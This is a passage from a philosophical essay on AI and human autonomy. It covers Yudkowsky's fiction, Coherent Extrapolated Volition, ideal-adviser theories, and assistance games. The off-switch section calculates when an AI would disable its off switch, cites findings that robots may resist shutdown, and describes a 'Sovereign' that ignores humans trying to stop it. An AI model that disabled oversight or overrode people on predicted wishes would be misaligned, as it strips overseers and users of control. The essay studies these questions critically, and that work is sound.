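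These accounts differ about what Stephen has lost. The verthandi is a person, so she has the same dignity as Helen. Velleman can explain why neither woman substitutes for the other, but he has more trouble explaining why Stephen should cling to Helen when he could respond to the value of the woman in front of him. Kolodny explains that easily. He has more difficulty explaining love that starts before two people have any history to value.

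These accounts also differ about copies. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, the dying traveller's Replica promises to love the traveller's wife. Kolodny's account raises the question of whether she has a relationship with the Replica, since he remembers their marriage but was not there for it. If the Replica is a second person, Velleman's account implies that she may come to love him too, but that he cannot make up for her husband's death. If she loved only her husband's qualities, she would have lost nothing, because the Replica has the same qualities.

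Stephen will probably come to love the verthandi on Mars, and Kolodny's account also explains why that love need not be an illusion or a betrayal. After ten years they will have a history together, which will give him good reasons to love her. But those reasons did not exist on the night he woke up, and the AI brought them about by taking him away from Helen. They may justify his staying with the verthandi without justifying what the AI did.

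### Who is missing from Stephen's grief

Some readers found the story insulting to women. One wrote that even a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls, yet Stephen never mentions a female colleague or anyone he plays games with, and the AI does not address this. This reader thought the story treated women solely as objects of romance and sex. Others asked what happened to gay and bisexual people, since the AI's plan is built on opposite-sex couples and hardly covers them. The partners the AI made for women never appear, and the AI declines to describe them.

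Defenders answered that the AI is supposed to be wrong and that the scene lasts only a few minutes, during which a man in shock thinks of his wife. Yudkowsky said that he imagined the verthandi as having different personalities and sometimes being rejected by men, not as uniform doormats. He also wondered whether women would defend the converse story, about Helen and her new companion, as readily as some readers had defended this one.

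The defence works for the AI but less well for the story. The AI tells Stephen that his daughter Lisa is healthy and that he will not see her for a long time either. Stephen never speaks of her. More attention to Lisa would have made the case against the AI much stronger, since its theory about what men and women want from each other doesn't cover fathers and daughters. Few parents would think a cleverer and more affectionate child made up for losing their own. The story leaves out nearly everyone a man can love except his wife, and so understates its point about particular people.

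### The Super Happy People's bargain

In *Three Worlds Collide*, a human spaceship investigating an exploding star meets two alien species. The Babyeaters have hundreds of children and eat nearly all of them while the children are fully conscious, which they consider their highest moral duty. Their word for "good" means "to eat children". The Super Happy People have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and they feel other beings' suffering as their own. They see human life much as the human crew sees Babyeater life, and their technology is too advanced for humans to resist.

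Their envoy, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, proposes that all three species blend their values and compensate one another for the changes:

- The Babyeaters will eat their young only before the young become conscious. The children will still run and scream, so that the ritual keeps its form.
- Humans will give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. They will also bear extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious, as a payment to the Babyeaters.
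- The Super Happy People will make the same payment. They will also learn to make art that humans like, acquire a sense of humour, and take their pleasure in more complicated ways, provided the total does not fall much.

Akon, who commands the human ship, finds this "unbelievably civilized". It is a fair exchange of concessions between sets of values, but the individuals who hold those values have no separate part in it. When the Babyeaters refuse, the Super Happy People destroy their ship and prepare to change the species by force. When Akon says that he cannot speak for all humankind, the Lady replies that his choice is strong evidence of what other human leaders would choose. She treats his answer as Darwall's parents treated their toddler's refusal, as information about what is wanted rather than as something that settles the matter.

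Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", Akon accepts, and some weeks later the ships arrive over Earth. By then many people have killed themselves, including a quarter of his crew, and some parents have killed their children. Akon is afraid of becoming someone who is not quite himself, but he thinks death would be a far larger change of the same kind, since it turns every part of a person into nothing. A capsule carries him up towards one of the ships, and on the way he pinches his arm and feels pain for what he expects to be the last time, after which he lives happily ever after.

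In the "True Ending", the ship's Confessor, whose job is to judge whether the crew are sane and who must never take command, stuns Akon and seizes the ship. The crew cut the only known route to Earth by blowing up the sun of Huygens, a human colony of fifteen billion people. The time allowed for evacuation is too short to save even a tenth of the planet's children. When the president of the clearinghouse that handles the colony's markets demands more time, her own Confessor stuns her. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" The people of Huygens had no more say in this than the people of Earth had in Akon's bargain, and most of them lost far more.

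### The case for accepting

The humans in the story have weak grounds for objecting to force, because they had planned to use it themselves. Before they heard the offer, the crew's best plan for the Babyeaters was to alter the children's minds, sterilise the adults, and imprison or kill any who resisted. They had not thought of compensating anybody. The Super Happy People would change themselves as well, and Akon believes they would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side.

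The Super Happy People's best argument is about children. Human adults have theories about why a life with pain in it is worth more, but a child who is hurt only wants the pain to stop. In the story, doctors treating a ten-year-old's broken finger numb it only partly. Babyeater adults also have a theory about why their children's suffering is noble. If humans may overrule that theory because the children do not share it, the Super Happy People may overrule human adults on the same grounds. Gabriel, citing Sen, warned that people can accept a deprivation because they have never known anything else, and the adults' theories may be an example of this.

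The argument justifies much less than the bargain, though. It counts against the doctors, and it may be a reason to raise future children without severe pain. But it does not show that anyone may remove an adult's capacity for embarrassment or heartbreak when she would rather keep it. The Super Happy People suffer in sympathy with her, but the Lady says they could alter their sympathy so that it moved them to help without causing them pain. Children's pain also doesn't justify making humans a species that eats infants, which is part of the bargain.

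### Approving only afterwards

Akon foresees that the altered humans will be glad of what the Super Happy People did to them. He expects the survivors to bitterly regret that parents killed their children, and also to regret that nobody ate the infants' bodies. The same alteration would produce both regrets, and both would feel sincere, which should worry anyone who relies on the altered humans' approval.

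A person's approval of a change is evidence that it was good only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. If a patient is three times as likely to be glad she had an operation when it helped her as when it did not, her gladness triples the odds that it helped. If the surgeon has also altered her so that she will be glad either way, her gladness does not change the odds. Researchers who formally model changing preferences have the same difficulty in deciding which version of a person should judge the outcome.

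The earlier judgement can be wrong too. People dread giving up drink and are later rightly glad they did. In the same month as *Failed Utopia*, Yudkowsky himself argued that a better world would frighten us and that utopias which merely reassure are dull. Our present attachment to pain also has causes we did not choose, including evolution and upbringing.

But most readers of *Three Worlds Collide* will side with the earlier judgement about one change. The story's future humans have legalised rape and find the old ban quaint. The Confessor, who is more than five hundred years old, recalls that his generation nearly overthrew the government over the legalisation. He has since decided that people who remember the old world should not rule the new one. Few readers will agree that the younger generation's ease with the change shows it was right, even though no alien altered the minds of that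 generation.

Parfit describes a smaller conflict of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may reasonably feel that only the young man she made the promise to could release her from it, and that he is no longer there.

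Akon's case is easier in one respect, because before the change there is only one Akon to ask. If he refuses, his refusal should settle whether anyone may alter him, even if he is wrong about which life would be better. The altered Akon would have the same authority over changes to himself. If humans defeated the Super Happy People a century later, they should not restore his pain against his will just because he had once feared losing it.

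## Extrapolated volition: acting on what people would want if they were wiser

The AI that parted Stephen from Helen knew how people would have wanted it programmed, but nobody had told it to act on that knowledge. Five years before that story, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal that would have required it to do so. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and would act on that instead of on what they ask for. This is an obvious remedy for most of what goes wrong with stated values, but it means that the AI takes its instructions from hypothetical, wiser versions of people.

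### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him. *Extrapolating* his volition means working out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This step is so small that we normally just say he wants box B.

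Yudkowsky lists several things the helper might do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes, hand him box B, burn box A, slip the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Most of these get Fred his diamond and so satisfy his values about equally, but they differ a good deal in who decides. If the helper opens the boxes, Fred chooses knowing where the diamond is, whereas if she secretly moves it, he gets the diamond but wrongly believes that he guessed right. The example shows that helping someone can mean departing from what he asks for, but not that the helper should choose for him, since she could have told him where the diamond was.

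Telling him is less of a solution when the question is hard. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different courses of study might lead him to different answers. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far such an extrapolation has gone:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At short distance Fred would readily agree once he heard it, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.
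- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain if he got a banana and also complain if he did not.

### Whose wishes count, and how they combine

The AI would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive when it starts, and would give the programmers no more weight than anyone else. The extrapolated Fred would know more and think faster, and Yudkowsky extends "faster" to include thinking better. He would be more the person he wishes he were. He would also have "grown up farther together" with other people, since nobody's views develop in isolation.

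Extrapolation changes Fred most when it makes him more the person he wishes he were. Suppose he decides to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. The AI predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Few people would object to that result, but the method lets one part of Fred overrule another. Yudkowsky's defence is that Fred himself decides which part prevails, because the AI counts only the desires he would want it to count.

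The AI then looks for *coherence*, or strong agreement among the extrapolated people. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives another example. If nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but people would disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and leave the choice of toppings alone.

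A strong bias towards "no" would protect people a good deal, but Yudkowsky decided against building it into the AI before he had finished the essay. He came to think that a clear enough agreement should be able to rewrite the AI's starting rules completely, and that a built-in need for compromise might prevent this. He therefore left the bias as something extrapolated humanity might choose for the world it wanted to live in. He did the same with his suggestion that the AI set a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, rather than optimise the details of individual lives. A person who wants to be left alone would have that protection only if the extrapolated people chose to grant it.

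One of Yudkowsky's correspondents asked why the AI should not extrapolate each person separately and leave everyone else's wishes out of it. Yudkowsky replied that starting with a collective process keeps both options open, because it could hand power to individuals, whereas separate individual processes could never redesign the rules between them. He accepted the risk that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He also refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. That worry about programmers is fair, but a majority's mistaken vote can harm a person as much as a programmer's mistaken right, and he does not show that the vote is less likely to go wrong.

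The best argument for the proposal is that people who disagree about nearly everything could still agree to it. Arbital compares them to two scientists who dispute the mass of the electron but both trust experiments to settle it. Someone who wants the AI to follow only her own extrapolated wishes can give others little reason to agree, so people may as well include everybody. This is a good reason to prefer the proposal to one person's list of principles. But the argument is about fairness between people, and a procedure can treat everybody equally without consulting any of them.

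### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered several safeguards. If people's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI calls a programmer or shuts itself down. If the extrapolated people do not want an AI of this kind, it replaces itself with something else or dissolves. It also looks ahead, and if people would predictably come to bitterly regret the rules, the rules change now. The programmers may stop the AI at any time before they finally release it, but they may not adjust it to get results they like better.

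The last safeguard is a *Last Judge*, a person whom the programmers choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. This single bit of information would let the judge block a future but not design one. Yudkowsky was not sure whether such a judge would be necessary, or how to set one up safely.

Yudkowsky recognised that horror is a poor test of whether the extrapolation has gone wrong. A visitor from 1800, shown the year 2000, might be appalled by marriages between black and white people. Yudkowsky thought it certain that something about even a very good future would horrify us, and his list of possibilities includes legal rape, which later turned up in *Three Worlds Collide*, and everyone being uploaded "whether they like it or not". A conscientious judge would therefore have to discount her own revulsion. But if the extrapolation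 had gone wrong, she would also see something revolting with sophisticated arguments in its favour, and it is hard to see how she could tell the difference. Even if she judged correctly, she would be answering once on behalf of billions, and someone whom the AI was about to upload against his will would have no veto of his own.

Yudkowsky holds people to a stricter standard when they deal with one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". No one can claim to act for Fred while he protests, because people predict one another too badly and enjoy interfering too much. Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to a powerful AI, partly because he thought an AI that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would be about as bad as a murderer. That gives the AI a reason to refuse the wish, but it doesn't by itself justify doing something else to Fred that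 he has refused. If Fred's protest matters only because human helpers are unreliable, a perfect predictor could ignore it. On Darwall's view, it also matters because the decision is Fred's, however accurately an AI can predict what he would want.

### Where the person drops out

Suppose the AI extrapolates Stephen Grass through centuries of learning. The wiser Stephen may have lost interest in Helen, as adults lose interest in the people they adored at seven. If the AI then acts on the wiser Stephen's wishes, the actual Stephen loses his wife because a wiser version of him no longer loves her. The wiser Stephen may instead love her more than ever. The procedure doesn't determine which in advance, because Stephen's attachment to Helen is one of the things the AI extrapolates.

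The wiser Stephen might also want the actual Stephen altered, and the clause about being more the people we wish we were gives some reason to expect this. He might even want the actual Stephen replaced by somebody better. If other people's idealised selves wanted the same for their actual selves, their wishes would cohere perfectly. Yudkowsky replies that the AI starts from the wishes of living people, who want to go on living and to be free, and that these wishes shape the result. But extrapolation is meant to drop some of the wishes it starts from, and these could be among them.

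Even if a wiser Stephen would want exactly what the actual Stephen wants, the wiser one is still answering for the actual one. Doctors do something similar when they try to predict what an unconscious patient would choose, but Stephen is awake and can answer for himself. To predict the wiser Stephen accurately, the AI might also have to model him in so much detail that the model was a person, created for his opinions. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to avoid this, and accepted that avoiding it might make the predictions less accurate.

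Yudkowsky saw the risk that people would treat the AI as an oracle. He wrote that it would have "no moral authority" and that nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. He hoped that it would give humanity emergency first aid and leave people to work out their own philosophies. He also expected ordinary voting to take over once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. These points partly answer the complaint. But the point about voting comes close to saying that people may decide for themselves once they would decide as the AI predicts, whereas authority matters most to Stephen when he disagrees.

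### An adviser who wants things on your behalf

Philosophers had already developed a version of this idea for individuals, as a theory of what is good for someone. In *ideal-adviser theories*, what is good for me depends on what an improved version of me would want. In the simplest form, it is whatever I would want if I had full information. This form fails in ordinary cases. For example, looking inside some boxes might be very good for Fred, who doesn't know what is in them. A fully informed Fred would not want to look, because he would already know what they contain.

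Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) refines the idea by asking what a person's informed self would want his actual self to want. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country, craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who has full knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus is not thirsty himself, but is considering what to seek if he were about to be in Lonnie's place.

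The repair deals with many cases in which the adviser no longer cares about what the actual person cares about. A wiser Stephen who no longer loves Helen can still see that the actual Stephen does, and can want him to stay with her. Yudkowsky's proposal already takes roughly this form, because it is based on what the extrapolated people would want the AI to do in the actual world, which includes their actual selves.

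The repair is less secure if the adviser thinks poorly of the life in question. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) compares the adviser's view of us to our own view of severe brain damage. Suppose Ana-Plus can hear structure in music that no human brain can follow. Ana, the piano teacher, might say that she would rather die than live with an injury that left her unable to follow a tune. Ana-Plus might feel the same about living as Ana. If so, she wants Ana's life to end, and by Railton's definition death would be good for Ana, even though Ana enjoys her opera and her pupils and has no idea that anything is missing.

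One answer is that Ana-Plus should instead imagine having Ana's tastes and not knowing what Ana lacks, in which case the life might seem perfectly good. This helps, since people with serious disabilities often rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect. But Ana-Plus still decides by her own standards how much Ana's contentment counts against everything missing from Ana's life. We could add that she must care about Ana, which would exclude contempt and bring Railton's view closer to Darwall's, but an Ana-Plus who cared about Ana could still favor a mercy killing.

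It seems better to say that nobody may kill Ana on Ana-Plus's advice, even if Ana-Plus is right about what is good for Ana. Railton was explaining what a person's good consists in, not who may act on it, and his theory can withstand the case if it is limited to that question. Treating Ana-Plus's wishes as instructions for an AI requires the further premise that whatever is best for Ana should happen to her, and the case gives us a strong reason to reject that premise.

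### Whether one adviser could know every life

Sobel's main objection is that the adviser cannot exist. To compare the lives Ana might lead, Ana-Plus must know what each is like, and reading reports of them is not enough. Suppose that in one of those lives Ana enters a convent at eighteen and never leaves. Part of what that life is like comes from never having lived any other, so someone who has also been a sailor and a surgeon cannot experience it as the nun does. We could let Ana-Plus live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then remember the nun's innocence without having it. Each life would also have given her its own sense of what makes a life worthwhile, and Sobel doubts that she could judge between them neutrally once she remembered them all.

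Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that what someone can appreciate depends on her character. Ana notices small faults in a performance because she worries, and a more easy-going woman would miss them. Someone able to appreciate every life open to Ana would need incompatible traits, or would be so unlike Ana that Ana could reasonably ask why this stranger's opinion should bind her. Even if the stranger knows more, Ana must also be able to see the stranger's standpoint as representing her own.

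The most promising reply to Sobel is to ask less of the adviser. Someone who has been both a lawyer and a teacher can say useful things about which job suits her, even though she came to the second with memories of the first. An adviser might reliably rule out some lives and leave the rest unranked. An AI would then have nothing to extrapolate on many questions, and so no excuse for taking those decisions away from the person.

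Rosati's objection is weaker when the idealised self is close to the actual one. Lonnie would accept his adviser's authority within a minute of hearing about the dehydration, so in following that advice he defers only to himself. Ana could not check Ana-Plus's reasons in this way, because ten thousand years of extrapolation separate them. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that critics and defenders of idealisation both overlook the very different roles it can play in a theory of a person's good. Its roles do seem to differ in these examples. Telling Lonnie about the milk corrects a mistake about how to get what he already wants, whereas Ana-Plus introduces new standards for what is worth wanting.

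### A self with a brain the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, presses this problem although he finds the theory attractive. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain as big as a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains tiny mirrors that bounce light around in complicated patterns, and he cannot explain its appeal in concepts Carlsmith has. Galaxy Joe says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has gone badly wrong. More facts would not help, because on this theory the idealised self's attitudes determine which world is better for Carlsmith.

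A smaller example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehood or bad logic. Readers finish it convinced that they have seen something true. An altruist who knows this beforehand has to decide whether her idealised self should have read it, and she cannot settle that by appealing to the views she would hold afterwards. Akon faced the same problem with the altered humans' gladness.

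Carlsmith looks for a way to pick out the right procedure and finds problems with each:

- *Full information* does not say how to resolve conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake, and the order in which she learns the facts may change where she ends up.
- *Her present views about how to reflect* may conflict too. Relying on them also places those views beyond criticism, and it is unclear why a wish about wishes, such as Fred's wish not to hate, should always beat an ordinary one.
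- *The views she would have after idealisation* lead in a circle, like telling people to choose the best voting system by a vote held under the best system. Brainwashing can pass this test, since its victims may call it enlightenment.

He still sees some use in idealisation. Knowing more would correct plain mistakes, such as fussing over a "puppy" that is really an unconscious robot. His possible idealised selves may also agree on a good deal. Hardly any would want to torture cats, which is a good sign that doing so would be a mistake for him. He also finds it helpful to picture a "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions do to others. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. He trusts it partly because it is not much cleverer than he is, and his trust fades as he imagines it becoming stranger.

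Carlsmith concludes that these imagined selves are advisers, and that a person has to choose which of them to listen to. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and become someone else. Such choices partly create a person's values, so nobody could have discovered the result beforehand. If that is right, an AI that acts on a prediction of what I would value is making a choice that I was supposed to make.

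Some people will find this too romantic, because a person who creates himself at twenty, in ignorance, can do a great deal of damage that a wiser self might have spared him. That is a reason to give him information and time. It supports deciding for him only when he cannot take the information in or when waiting would be disastrous. Yudkowsky thought humanity was in such an emergency, which explains why he was willing to go further than an ordinary adviser should.

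### A goal for the second AI

Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that he might abandon extrapolated volition within a year. Arbital still presents it as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, if its makers are extremely confident they can align it to something very complicated. It is not meant for the first such system, which should carry out limited tasks. A project's members might agree beforehand to use it for their second system, after the first has removed the immediate danger. Even phrases like "know more" are hard to specify without introducing value judgements, and the goal refers to itself.

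A 2023 note signed with Yudkowsky's initials goes further. It concerns a proposal to combine people's wishes through bargaining, with a randomly chosen person becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the others and an empty universe is worth 0, failure is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. The other 99 per cent would do slightly better by surrendering the whole future in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky credits the point to Thomas Cederborg, and writes that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, is not reliably clever enough to implement the proposal. He adds that trying to do so was probably not a good move for humans of ordinary intelligence, even with a long time to think.

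The proposal also depends on the extrapolated people agreeing about more than hell and paperclips. In a later essay, Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient hypothesis, which nobody has yet defended, that most people's values would converge if they reflected. Two utilitarians can agree on nearly every practical question today, although one would fill the universe with bliss and the other, who cares only about preventing suffering, would prefer it empty. Carlsmith still expects that many people would consider one another's ideal futures far better than paperclips.

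He also quotes Yudkowsky's description of two ways to build a safe AI. One is a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what people would want if they were wiser, and can therefore safely run the galaxies while ignoring any human who tries to stop it. The other does not want exactly what people want but lets them correct it. However long Stephen objected to the Sovereign, it would change course only if his wiser self had already objected.

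## Assistance games: a machine that learns what a human wants

Yudkowsky's Sovereign is safe only if its picture of what people want is exactly right. In 2016 a group at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a machine that would aim at whatever a particular human wants without knowing at first what that is. It would find out by watching her and working alongside her. An *assistance game* is the mathematical model of this arrangement. Its main attraction is that the machine has a reason to ask questions and to let a person stop it, though how long that reason lasts matters a lot for someone in Ana's position.

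### How the game works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with having a robot learn a person's reward function just by watching her. A robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function might try to get coffee for itself. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as she can is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare supplies. The paper's solution is for the human and the robot to share the human's reward function, with part of it hidden from the robot.

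The game has the following parts:

- *States*, written s, are the ways the world can be.
- *Actions* are what each player can do in a round, written aH for the human and aR for the robot. Together with the current state, they fix how likely each next state is.
- The *reward*, R(s, aH, aR; θ), is a number that both players receive in every round. They try to make its total as large as possible, with later rounds usually counting for a little less.
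- The *parameter* θ (theta) sets what the human cares about and how much. It stays the same throughout. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value was at the start.

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts with no idea what θ is, but knows that she makes two staples only when θ is below one third. If it sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and one third. It then acts on the average of that range, one sixth, and makes 90 staples.

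She can also choose her action to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better. Making two staples would give her 1.02, and making one of each would give her 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 from her own action and gains 4.1 from the robot's. The robot also has a reason to ask her questions, since it shares her score and an answer may show it how to raise that score.

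Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play as well as possible while tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. Anything the human did earlier matters only through its effect on one or the other. An order she gives the robot counts as evidence of what she wants, much as the toddler's refusal did for the parents in Darwall's example.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same group, reduces the question of control to a single decision by a robot that has a plan and an off switch. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human by disabling the switch or in some other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

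Suppose Ana's AI is deciding whether to book a theatre for her opera. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the booking is worth 10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10 because she would rather revise the score first. Ana knows which is true and will choose accordingly.

| What the AI does | Booking is good (70%) | Booking is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
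| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells Ana and waits | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 3 more than acting only because Ana would stop a mistake. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. If the AI becomes 99 per cent sure that the booking is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If it becomes certain, both are worth 10 and it gains nothing from Ana's answer.

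The AI would then be indifferent between waiting and acting, so a small disadvantage to waiting would be enough to make it act, as would a small risk that Ana chooses wrongly. If she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 9.5 to an AI that is certain, so it does better to disable the switch. With these payoffs, the AI waits only if Ana is less likely to be wrong than it is. At her 5 per cent error rate, she could stop the AI when it was 70 per cent sure, but it would disable the switch if it was 99 per cent sure.

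Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human chooses rationally, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it loses by doing so if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain, waiting is best only when the human is perfectly rational. The robot would have no reason to wait if lightning pressed the switch at random, because lightning does not strike more often when the plan is bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result in a different version of the game. If the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

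Even an AI that knew θ perfectly might not know that the theatre had flooded, and would have reason to listen to Ana if she did. Its reason to defer disappears only when it is also sure of the facts that matter. But *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues found that a robot with private information may resist being shut down even though it shares the human's goals.

The Berkeley group accepted that deference should sometimes fail. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own should not show her an off switch. Few people would disagree, but the model rates toddlers and adults on the same scale, by how well they choose. An adult whose choices are sufficiently worse than the machine's predictions is in the toddler's position. For Darwall, an adult's refusal has weight even when she is wrong about her own good, and the payoff table does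 not include that weight. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) draws the opposite lesson from the same mathematics, arguing that a robot can do better for someone than plain obedience only if it sometimes disobeys her.

### From paperclips to Minecraft

For years researchers solved only very small assistance games. The robot has to plan for every θ it considers possible and everything it might learn later, so the calculation quickly becomes enormous. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that reduces the work by an exponential factor and doesn't require assuming that the human is rational. Even so, most of the games researchers solved had about ten possible goals or fewer.

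In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled assistance games up to one with more than 10 to the power 400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Both score a point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose one for each mistake. The assistant learns to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and simulates the results of its own moves. If someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks. With a simulated person, it built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the actions the person needed from about 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

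A more standard training method failed because most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers tried scoring the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this might be dangerous, since it could gain by stopping the human from building and building instead. A shared score removes that incentive, but the one in this game ignores who places each block, so a fast enough assistant could leave the person with nothing to do without losing any points.

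Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers might train chat assistants this way. Messages would be the actions, and a written task would be θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Laidlaw and colleagues present this as a plan for future work and describe training on human ratings as the dominant method in 2025.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for games played over many rounds. In the long run, the two players earn on average at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

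Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, showed how easily a confident robot can override someone by accident. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The shape she wants needs the next block at the side, but the other could take it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts 25 per cent confident that she wants this shape. If she puts her block at the side, its confidence rises only to 40 per cent, because someone building the other shape would do the same half the time. The robot then puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side and completes the same wrong shape.

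The proposed remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have put her block on top to make that clear, so when she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants this one. In one class of games, this lets a person achieve any of the possible goals, whatever the robot believed at first. It gives her much more control, although she still exercises it by changing what the robot believes.

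### What happens when θ is known

In an assistance game, the human is both a source of information about θ and the person whose reward the machine tries to maximize. The first role gives her some protection while the machine is learning. An AI that still has a lot to find out about Ana has reason to keep her alive and let her act freely, since she reveals less about her wishes if she is frightened.

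Once the machine knows θ, the human has nothing left to tell it about what she wants. Lazarski and Fisac note that the game then becomes a single-player problem, with human and robot acting as a centralised "hive mind". She may still be useful for carrying out tasks, but that gives her little protection if the machine can do them better.

Her other role does not by itself protect her life. The machine calculates R from the state, the actions and θ, and none of these requires her to be alive. The original game gives her a move in every round and does not include the possibility of her death. If we add that possibility, she does nothing after she dies, and the machine can still calculate R.

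Suppose θ scores only the four outcomes Ana mentioned: the opera, her brother's company, her pupils' results and a calm house. The scores total 80 if she lives and 95 if the AI replaces her. An AI that is certain of this will replace her. It will not ask first, because she would refuse and the total would stay at 80. Her refusal could not change its belief about θ either, since no evidence can shift a belief held with certainty.

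### Russell's replies

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019), who co-wrote both 2016 papers, develops them into a general proposal for AI based on three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell would not accept that θ could contain only four outcomes. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, and then said which you preferred, he would count everything that could affect your answer. He calls preferences in this sense "all-encompassing". θ therefore includes Ana's wish to stay alive and her wish to run her own life. He has also said that people do not want to lose their abilities and autonomy by depending on machines, so a well-designed machine would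 sometimes refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, as a parent does.

This reply works better for a machine that learns from behaviour than for one that works from a list. Ana never told her AI that she wanted to live, but she looks both ways before crossing the road. A competent learner that watched her for a week would give weight to her survival.

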